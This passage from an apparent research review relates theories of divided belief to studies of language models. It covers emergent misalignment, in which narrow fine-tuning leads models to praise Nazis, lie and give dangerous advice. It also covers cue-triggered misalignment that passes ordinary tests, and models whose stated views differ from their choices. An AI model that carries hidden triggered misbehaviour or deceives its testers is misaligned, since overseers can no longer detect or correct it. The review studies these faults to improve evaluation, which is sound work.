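The best-known evidence of spread through behaviour is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

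The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues counted 20 per cent of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 they had fixed in advance. When they fine-tuned a model on the same kind of code, but with the user saying they wanted it for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

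Other faults can spread too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of faulty examples, such as wrong financial advice, and tested them on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They removed every test question that fell within the subject of the training, so the remaining questions measured only spread. If a model behaved badly at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, they calculated

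Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always behaves badly.

| Model | Average Δ over eight behaviours | Δ for deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
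| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, so the faults in the training answers caused the spread. Before fine-tuning, the models already counted as deceptive in 46 to 70 per cent of their answers. For a model that started at 60 per cent, a Δ of 0.4 in the table means a rise to 76 per cent. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have come from reduced ability. Qwen3.8 may have avoided the spread because the fine-tuning adjusted only some parts of its unusual design. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between spread and the number of parameters.

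They also found that the original demonstration doesn't carry over well. On average across their eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of about zero on Betley's eight questions. It still made the models more discriminatory (Δ of 0.18), which those questions didn't detect. So a single rate can miss much of the spread, and an error that seems contained may have had effects that nobody measured.

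### Why a narrow fault might spread

Emergent misalignment can come from training on insecure code, which isn't a false belief, so its connection to Egan isn't obvious. Nadaf gives two kinds of explanation for the misalignment. In the first, the model treats the examples as evidence about who is writing them, infers that the assistant is reckless or malicious, and applies this conclusion everywhere. That is close to Egan's picture of a belief that spreads through inference. In the second, fine-tuning changes weights that help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also govern unrelated behaviour.

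Nadaf tested these explanations on Qwen2.5 14B. He had the model read the same responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the model's activity came from the descriptions. He found similar differences across four unrelated subjects, including code, before any harmful fine-tuning.

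Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the original pattern to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. So the spread seems to depend on something the model already used across subjects. This fits Egan's premise that, in a unified mind, one mistake can misdirect behaviour of every kind.

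However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could keep the fault and confine it. Nadaf used only one model, and his fine-tuning didn't reproduce Betley's contrast in the model's answers. The model trained on code for a security course gave at least as many misaligned answers as the one trained on plain insecure code. The stated purpose of the code made a difference only in his more sensitive measurements of the model's internal calculations.

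Errors also spread unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning changed a model's activity in overlapping ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The model's activity on a question before fine-tuning could also help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. The pretrained model's connections may therefore partly determine where an error spreads.

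### Poisonous fish

In some experiments, the fault did stay tied to a context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to Betley's ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

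They did the same with insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. As a cue, they told the model to give its answer as a piece of text in Python. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions.

| Model and share of insecure code | Without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 20 per cent | Under 0.4 per cent | 22.3 per cent |
| GPT-4o, 90 per cent | Under 0.4 per cent | 25.0 per cent |
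| GPT-4.1, 20 per cent | Under 2.1 per cent | 31.2 per cent |
| GPT-4.1, 90 per cent | Under 2.1 per cent | 43.3 per cent |

Even when harmless conversations made up only a tenth of the training data, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. We would expect this if training makes a network's answers depend on the source of the text, as with the herbal remedy. Training on insecure code alone does nothing to confine the misbehaviour to code. Adding harmless conversations penalises misbehaviour in conversation, so the model learns to misbehave only when the input resembles the insecure code.

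The results don't show that training contained the fault because the fault was harmful. Repeating the fish experiment with a harmless quirk, such as recipes that rhyme only when they include fish, could test this. If the rhyming also appeared only in answers about the sea, the model would be separating its sources whether or not they were faulty.

Containment still limits the damage, whatever caused it. If one conversation in ten contained a cue, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 90 per cent insecure code would give misaligned answers less than 3 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 per cent on the same questions when the model was fine-tuned on insecure code alone. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different experiments, but it illustrates the benefit that Egan claims for division.

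Quarantine has the same drawback here as in people, because a developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would find almost nothing to correct. Dubiński and colleagues also took models fine-tuned on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could then pass the ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. The security-course data had seemed harmless in Betley's study, but when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on them, it showed significant misalignment if the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. The original tests had missed this broad fault because they didn't include that cue.

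### When a user says London is the capital of France

Egan's argument also requires an agent that can't refuse certain beliefs. Language models can't refuse their training, but we can ask whether they accept false claims that users make in conversation. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) puts 3,462 false claims into 19 forms each, such as "The capital of France is London", "Remember that London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London".

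They used only facts that the model had got right without the claim. After the claim, they asked whether London was the capital of France and whether Paris was. A model that said yes to London and no to Paris had followed the claim, and one that did the opposite had kept to what it knew. They counted only these two outcomes and measured how often the models followed the claim.

The 16 models analysed were more likely than average to follow claims that were phrased as commands, cited an authority or used the tone an adult takes with a child. They were less likely to follow hedged claims and reports of what someone else believed. Instruction-tuned models were mostly less likely to follow claims than the versions without that training. Larger Llama and Gemma models were less likely to follow them than smaller ones, but instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed most claims at every size.

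So models don't simply accept whatever they read, and how readily they accept it varies a lot between model families. The test may also exaggerate acceptance, because the models could answer only yes or no, a restriction critics have also objected to in the experiments on people. One of the more effective forms was "Suppose London is the capital of France", where saying yes to London may be the right way to go along with the supposition. That would be acceptance in Stalnaker's sense rather than belief. The prompted facts in Slocum's experiment look similar, since the model used them widely but often gave them up when challenged.

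A prompt does not change a model's weights, so a false claim that the model accepts from a user normally affects only that conversation. In this respect each conversation is a separate fragment, though the separation comes from how people use these systems.

Within a conversation, one claim can weaken a model's support for others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it supports a claim P, both alone and in a sentence of the form "Given x, P". They defined the stability of P as

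γ(P) = the share of other claims x for which Pr(P | x) stays above the threshold for belief,

where x ranges over the claims the model doesn't reject. In the typical model, beliefs about the locations of cities had an average stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about what drugs treat. Two claims about different cities usually have no bearing on each other, so a belief that gives way under many of them is probably not giving way through inference. The method may overstate this a little, because uncertainty about whether a sentence was true or false counted against the belief.

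The measure did help predict behaviour. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs that a model held equally strongly in isolation, then challenged the model repeatedly in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3 per cent).

### Building a barrier

Some researchers have tried to confine what a model learns. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a method called gradient routing in 2024. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how it can keep knowledge of a subject, such as biology, in a known set of weights:

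1. The developer labels the training text as biology or not, and reserves some of the weights for biology.
2. When the model trains on biology, the developer blocks changes to the weights that are meant to stay free of it.
3. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

We can see why this should work by adding a mask to the earlier formula for interference. Let mᵢ be 1 for each weight that training on biology may change and 0 for every other weight. A step on biology, lesson A, then changes the error on another lesson, B, by about

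−η Σᵢ mᵢ g_A,i g_B,i,

where g_A,i and g_B,i are the gradients for weight i. Only weights with a mask of 1 contribute, so biology can't alter what the other weights store. But some versions of the method also have shared weights that both kinds of text update and that the developer keeps, so some biology could remain in them.

This containment can hurt a model's performance. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a model trained on Wikipedia with the original form of gradient routing finished training with roughly the error that a comparison model, trained on lightly filtered text, had reached after a fifth of its training. This is partly because the original method also stops gradients from passing back through the masked parts of the network, which disrupts the updates to other weights. A variant called SGTM lets those gradients through and blocks only the changes to the protected weights.

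Gradient routing can also be applied to behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a version for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The developer adds two small sets of weights to the model, one to keep and one to remove after training. When a detector flags unwanted behaviour, training leaves the first set unchanged and doubles the update to the second, which keeps the total pressure to learn about the same.

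Each version depends on someone knowing which examples to confine. A developer with perfect labels could delete the bad examples. Routing is more attractive when the labels miss some, because a model that already stores its biology knowledge in the reserved weights may use them for unlabelled biology too. Egan's agents have one advantage here, since a belief that comes from a particular alarm or illusion is already linked to its source.

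Developers can also try to confine bad behaviour to prompts that contain a particular statement. In inoculation prompting, the training examples include a statement that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that the model won't learn to behave that way generally. Dubiński and colleagues found that this kept misalignment out of ordinary answers, but the statement itself then triggered misalignment. So did harmless statements of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on responses that the model had produced itself reduced the problem without removing it.

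Sutradhar and Roger tried to build a barrier of this kind for beliefs. They trained a model on documents about many false facts. Each document began with a labelled space containing its false fact, so that the model would learn to believe whatever appeared there. When the space contained a fact the model had never trained on, the model went along with it, without mentioning the label, 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

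Whether the belief stayed within the labelled space depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, even when the text and label were the same. At the lowest of three rates, the model's belief in a fact rose only when the fact was in the labelled space. At two and four times that rate, the model also came to believe it when the space was absent.

The confined beliefs were also weaker than those from separate fine-tuning, especially when a user pushed back. This fits the earlier suggestion that the more strictly a state is quarantined, the less it looks like belief. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because each separately trained model had read 10,000 documents about the fact, while the model with the confined beliefs had read none.

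### Does ordinary training provide a barrier?

Ordinary training may provide some containment, even if developers have to engineer a stricter kind. Gradient routing is meant to put knowledge in weights that a developer can identify and delete, but a mind could limit a false belief's influence without meeting that standard. Mixing harmless conversations into the training data was enough to confine much of the misbehaviour in Dubiński's models, although nobody had designed a barrier.

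Slocum and colleagues used much the same remedy when they added web pages to stop a false fact from turning up in unrelated answers. A language model's main training data is also a mixture, on a far larger scale, so the model may tie many errors to the kind of text they came from. We can't tell how often this happens from the experiments on false facts and misalignment, because the researchers introduced the errors by fine-tuning models that had already finished their main training. We would expect errors to spread most easily when they come from a narrow set of fine-tuning examples.

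Slocum's results include a pattern that resembles quarantining beliefs by reliability. Models were most likely to use the least plausible facts in one setting and reject them in another, while plausible falsehoods spread more evenly and were harder to distinguish from real knowledge. But the models had seen a great deal of text that contradicted the implausible facts, which could explain the difference without any general tendency to isolate doubtful beliefs. The pattern also doesn't stop plausible errors from spreading, and models are least able to correct those.

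## Should more capable models be expected to have more coherent beliefs?

More capable models should contradict themselves less on questions that have a settled answer, at least when the questions are asked in the same setting. There is much less reason to expect them to act on one set of beliefs in every setting. In one 2026 study, the most capable model's answers changed most with the context.

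A model can be coherent in some ways and not in others. Its storage is coherent if all its answers about a topic draw on the same stored information. Its answers are coherent if they agree across wordings and contexts. Its actions are coherent if they fit what it says. A model that stores two correct copies of a fact gives coherent answers even though its storage is divided. A model might also say in every conversation that a drug is unsafe, but still order the drug when given a purchasing tool.

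### Why capable models might contradict themselves less

The oldest argument for coherence is about betting, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose an agent's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7 in the fragment it uses to plan a picnic and 0.4 in the fragment it uses to manage a farm. When planning the picnic, the agent will pay $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains. When managing the farm, it will sell the same bet for $4. A bookmaker who sells the agent the bet at $7 and buys it back at $4 makes $3 whether or not it rains. Each fragment obeys the laws of probability, so the loss comes entirely from the difference between them.

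People could easily exploit this in language models, because they can ask the same question many times in any context. But the bookmaker needs two fragments that both set prices. In the predator example, the flight fragment only makes the agent run, so nobody can trade against it. An agent could also keep a record of its bets and refuse to reverse one at a loss, without settling which credence is right. And the benefits of division elsewhere may outweigh a sure loss of $3. The argument shows that division can harm an agent, and that the harm grows when different fragments guide the same kind of choice.

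Ordinary training penalises some contradictions, even though it never offers a network bets. Suppose a model predicts "Canberra" as the capital of Australia with probability 0.9 in English text and 0.3 in Swahili text, and the next word is always "Canberra" in both languages. Its errors are 0.15 and 1.74 bits, an average of 0.94. If it used the average probability, 0.6, in both languages, its error would be 0.74 bits. Replacing two conflicting predictions with their average always lowers the average error when the right continuation is the same in both contexts, because −log₂ p rises more steeply as p falls.

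Training can do better by raising both probabilities towards 1. A model that answers correctly at least 99 per cent of the time in each of two contexts can give conflicting answers at most 2 per cent of the time. So models can become coherent just by becoming accurate, even if they store each fact twice. This works only where the sources agree, and they disagree about the herbal remedy.

Developers also train for consistency directly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites several attempts that aim to make models less likely to flatter users and harder to talk into breaking their rules, and suggests that its own test of coherence could supply a training reward. Instruction tuning may already help. Dies and colleagues found that their instruction-tuned models usually had more stable beliefs than versions without the tuning, though the size of the difference varied and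 the untuned versions were sometimes more stable.

Written-out reasoning can also make a model more coherent, because it can bring together facts that the model stores separately, as it did in Balesni and colleagues' tests. A model that reasons for longer could check its beliefs against each other without changing how it stores them.

### Why more capacity might not help

Extra capacity weakens the argument that dividing beliefs saves processing but not, on Egan's account, the argument that division limits the damage from bad sources. If more capable models tended to be more coherent, that would fit the processing argument better, but it would not refute the damage argument unless those models were also no better at discounting bad sources than less capable ones.

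The need to match many sources is a better reason to expect contradictions in networks, and it remains as models grow. A small model that can't tell a news article from a video script will treat the two alike, so it will be consistent by default. A larger model can tell them apart and match each one, even where they disagree.

More capable models also work in more contexts, which gives them more chances to contradict themselves. Suppose a model makes a mistake 2 per cent of the time and answers the same question in 10 contexts. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that it is right every time is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. For a better model that makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time but answers in 100 contexts, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. So a model can become more reliable in each context and still be more likely to contradict itself somewhere.

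### Ranking five hundred outcomes

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with scale concerns preferences, which aren't beliefs but face a similar test. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose the one they preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a score to each outcome. They assumed that an outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and that the probability of a model choosing x over y is

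P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one set of scores predicts a model's choices well, the model is choosing as if it had a single ranking.

The scores predicted choices more accurately for larger models, which also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all trios, while the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. An agent with cyclic preferences is also exposed to a sure loss, since it will pay a little for each swap and end up with the outcome it started with.

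One test of coherence involves beliefs as well as values. A coherent agent should value "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" at the average of the values it gives to each possible Democratic winner, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Larger models came closer to this, even though they weren't given the probabilities.

Ajavi and colleagues object that a ranking is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the choices extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote three better and three worse variations on each, making a ladder of seven rungs. A ladder about a medical advance might run from slight relief for patients to a full cure. They compared every rung with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better rung less often than a worse one. The table shows how often this was true for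 three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Answering at once | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3 per cent | 58.2 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 per cent | 74.3 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 per cent | 58.6 per cent |

Reasoning helped all three models, and it helped more than size did. The middle-sized model beat the largest in both columns. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent, but they haven't tested this.

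The test is strict, since a model fails a ladder if it chooses one rung 9 times out of 20 and the next one up 8 times. It would also fail if it steadily preferred the worse rungs, which would be odd but coherent. Another model, GPT-5.5, confirmed the order of the rungs to help rule out badly made ladders, so the standard is partly GPT-5.5's opinion. But bad ladders can't explain all the failures, because reasoning raised the scores by 17 to 33 points. The results cover only three recent models from one family, so they don't contradict Mazeika's trend, which covers a much wider range of ability.

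### The same question in a news article and a vlog

Mazeika's test uses nearly the same bare question format every time. The rankings stayed stable under rewording, translation and the addition of unrelated text at the start of the prompt. But a divided agent whose fragments are each consistent would also pass, just as Lewis would have given consistent directions to anyone who questioned him only on the train.

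In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or gave them no setting. The models then chose between two countries at a time, from a set of 15, on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two had more objective answers (which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). The researchers compared every pair of settings on each question, for a total of 60 comparisons per model.

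| Model | Comparisons in which the setting changed the choices significantly |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 60 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 of 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 |

The smallest model changed the least across contexts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable, changed the most. Five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend, but these results go against the idea that more capable models are more consistent.

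If models contradict themselves mainly where sources conflict, the setting should affect their answers about taste more than their answers about life expectancy. Across all five models it did, with significant changes in 40 per cent of the comparisons about taste and 31 per cent of the others. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with changes in 19 of the 40 comparisons on taste and 14 of the 20 on democracy and life expectancy. One explanation is that Claude's answers are steadier, so even a tiny shift is statistically significant. The shifts on democracy and life expectancy do look small, because the gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries moved by 0.4 places across settings on these questions, compared with 1.9 places on taste.

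Trhlik and colleagues also repeated a version of Mazeika's experiment with 50 outcomes. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across settings, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. So the models seem to have a different, fairly orderly set of preferences in each setting, as we would expect of a fragmented agent.

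We could also explain this without fragments. A model that writes a video script may be writing what a vlogger would say, as a novelist does for a character. That would be acceptance in Stalnaker's sense, and the model's own view, if it has one, could be the same throughout. The choices are consistent with both explanations.

### One number behind sixteen answers

For beliefs, the clearest sign that coherence improves with capability comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings:

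- a patient who might have chronic kidney disease
- a player who might be the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden identities
- a social science experiment whose result the model had to predict.

Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all sixteen answers by one hidden number z, the model's degree of belief about that case. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

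ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · ln(z / (1 − z)),

where p is the probability that the model says yes, and α and β are constants fitted to each question, with β above zero. The model should therefore say yes more often the more strongly it believes that, for instance, the patient has the disease. If its answers don't come from anything like a single belief, no value of z will fit them all.

They estimated z for new cases from the model's three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower, and the results broadly improved with general ability. For the best models, the rule fitted in two settings also predicted decisions in the third.

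In another test, allowing each case two hidden numbers produced no detectable improvement. This counts against one kind of division, in which one fragment guides what a model says about a patient and a conflicting fragment guides its decisions. If the models were divided in that way, a second number should have helped.

Weaker models did show a mismatch between their stated probabilities and their choices. Suppose a model says an event is 60 per cent likely but refuses a bet that pays $2 if it happens and costs $1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1, or $0.80, on average, so the refusal looks incoherent. Weaker models often demanded a higher probability before acting when the researchers described a decision as a bet than when they described the same decision in other ways. The strongest models hardly did this. Smolin and Wilder point out that a cautious agent might reasonably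 refuse some bets, but caution can't explain much of the mismatch if it disappears in stronger models.

All sixteen questions about a patient came with the same description of that patient. The experiment shows that capable models are consistent across kinds of question, but we can't tell from it whether they would stay consistent if the patient appeared in a novel or an insurance claim. The models also only stated their decisions, and none ordered a test. Two copies of the same medical knowledge could produce the same consistency, so the results don't settle how the models store their beliefs.

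### Looking inside

Dies and colleagues come closer to measuring what models store, since they estimate a model's support for a claim from its internal activity. They studied 12 models with 3 to 73 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. Some of the smallest had less stable beliefs than larger models of the same family, particularly about what drugs treat. But stability was not consistently related to the number of parameters or layers across the three subjects they studied.

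They also tested the estimates against the laws of probability, using a logic in which a sentence can be true, false or neither. In this logic "Given x, P" can be true only if P is true, so a coherent model should never give the conditional a higher probability of being true than P. For every model and subject, at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs of claims obeyed this rule and the three others like it. But the violations were usually small. Making a typical pair coherent required changing each probability by about 1.5 percentage points for claims about cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for definitions of words.

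These models were almost never exactly coherent, but they were often close. A gambler who knew their internal probabilities in detail could in principle find many sets of bets that the models were sure to lose, though most of the losses would be tiny. Some of the violations may come from the classifiers that estimated the probabilities. A different estimation method gave quite different stability scores, though in a similar order.

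Belief in the same claims also tended to be unusually fragile across models, even after Dies and colleagues allowed for how strongly each model believed them. This suggests that stability depends partly on the claim, such as how the training text treats it, as well as on how capable the model is. The link between stability and behaviour under challenge is weaker than it first appears, because the uncertainty range excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11 of the 36 comparisons.

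### What longer reasoning does

Written-out reasoning improved coherence in Ajavi's tests, but longer reasoning goes with less predictable mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same tasks at least 30 times each on models released in 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, programming jobs and questions about safety. The researchers split each model's error into two parts:

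error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. If a model chooses the same wrong answer every time, all of its error is bias, but if it chooses a different wrong answer each time, most of its error is variance.

Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that made the models reason for longer. This was partly because those questions were harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a much higher share of variance, though they were about as accurate on average. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, usually lowered this share slightly, perhaps because the models used the extra room to correct mistakes.

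Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. Their bias fell much faster than their variance as they grew.

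The share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise with size while the variance itself falls, so a larger share doesn't mean that bigger models contradict themselves more. Suppose a small model has bias² of 0.30 and variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each. The share of variance doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, but the variance halves. The large model's answers vary less from one attempt to the next, although its remaining mistakes are less consistent. The measure also concerns repeated attempts at a task, not agreement among beliefs. A divided mind with fixed fragments could give the same wrong answer every time in one context and the same right answer every time in another, with no variance in either.

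Smolin and Wilder's experiment with reasoning shows how both results can be true. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, then sampled several answers about how likely something was from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers that followed the same reasoning agreed better with one another and usually predicted one another's decisions better.

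Reasoning therefore lets a model keep its answers consistent with the text it has just written, but another attempt may start from different text. Although the model's stored information doesn't change between attempts, its answers can agree within each attempt and still differ from one attempt to another. The model can't detect this unless someone puts the attempts side by side. Hägele and colleagues did something like this by averaging o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts. The variance fell in proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. A model that is sending emails or moving money usually can't average over attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

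### What long conversations do

A model's answers can also shift as reading and conversation add to its context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, gave them a long task, then asked again. In one task, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. In another, a model read long political texts and then answered questions about issues such as gun control. The researchers also had the models choose between tools or actions that each implied a view, and checked whether their choices changed.

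| Model | Stated view changed after debate | Action changed after debate | Stated view changed after reading | Action changed after reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 per cent | 40.6 per cent | 13.5 per cent | 10.1 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 per cent | 40.0 per cent | 18.4 per cent | 17.8 per cent |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 per cent | 23.9 per cent | 12.2 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
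| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 per cent | 17.8 per cent | 6.7 per cent | 15.6 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 per cent | 25.6 per cent |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 per cent | 23.3 per cent |

Geng and colleagues think that the beliefs of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 shifted less after reading because these models learn less from long contexts. If so, this is another way a weaker model can look more coherent. But DeepSeek's beliefs shifted more than Claude's in debate, so the shifts don't consistently increase with ability.

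Some of these changes may be reasonable, since even an agent with coherent credences should be open to changing its mind after hearing a good argument for ten rounds. To test whether the models were responding to evidence, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. The shifts didn't consistently shrink. The models also tended to move towards the political side of whatever they had read. That looks more like matching the source than weighing arguments, although the masking may have left plenty of relevant material in texts of up to 80,000 words.

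The models' stated views and actions did not always change together. After debate, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views, while DeepSeek's stated views changed nearly twice as often as its actions. When one model tried to persuade another, stated views mostly shifted in the first few rounds, but actions kept shifting as the conversation went on, so someone who checked only the stated views would have thought the model had stopped changing.

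Irrelevant text can also change a model's confidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on science, trivia and arithmetic questions. Adding a passage from an unrelated question lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence on the science questions from 0.85 to 0.71 and GPT-4o's from 0.93 to 0.86. A coherent agent's confidence wouldn't change. GPT-4o was also less affected on the trivia questions. On arithmetic, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8 per cent to 2. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly. These results suggest that models got better at ignoring what they should ignore, though two models can't show a general trend.

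### Do preferences stated in a test affect actions?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-scoring option in over 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to test something closer to action than these answers. They offered models outcomes the models had ranked highly as a reward for good work on essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and a panel of other models judged the quality blind.

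They conclude that coherent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere. The warning is fair, but the experiment tests only one way preferences could matter. A model that already writes as well as it can cannot write a better essay for a reward, but its preferences might still determine which of two grants it recommends.

### When is a contradiction a lie?

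Lying means asserting something you believe is false, so testing whether a language model lies requires finding out what it believes. Smolin and Wilder give the example of MASK, a 2025 test by Richard Ren and colleagues that compares models' statements with the beliefs testers elicit from them. A model that says one thing in the belief test and the opposite when it has a reason to mislead may be lying, or different beliefs may be guiding its answers in the two contexts.

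A contradiction is weaker evidence that a model is lying if the model often contradicts itself when it is honest. Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's statements in a test for lying are lies, and that every lie contradicts something the model said earlier. If 20 per cent of its honest statements also do so, the probability that a contradicting statement is a lie is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about 21 per cent. If only 2 per cent do, the probability is about 72 per cent. So if capability makes models more coherent, as we might expect from the arguments about betting and prediction error, contradictions become better evidence of lying. They remain weak evidence if more capable models instead adapt more closely to each context.

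Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. If GPT-4o has a single, unified set of beliefs and desires, the denial looks like a lie or a failure of self-knowledge. If it is fragmented, a sincere answer about equality may come from training on such questions, while something else guides its choices between numbers of lives. Trhlik's results suggest that the exchange rate itself may also hold only in one setting.

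The damage-control argument implies that honesty tests can miss some of a model's beliefs. If a mind lets a doubtful belief guide only one kind of task, general questions won't reveal it, even though the mind isn't trying to hide anything. Dubiński's models similarly gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions and dangerous answers after a mention of fishing, though their division came from the mixture of training data.

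Internal measurements have the same problem. A classifier trained on plain statements, such as that a city is in India, may detect the information behind those statements and miss whatever guides the model in a long task. A reading taken while Slocum's model was criticising its false law of gravity would have suggested that the model knew the law was false, while a reading taken during its calculations might have suggested that it believed the law. Testers should therefore take readings in the context where the behaviour they are studying occurs.

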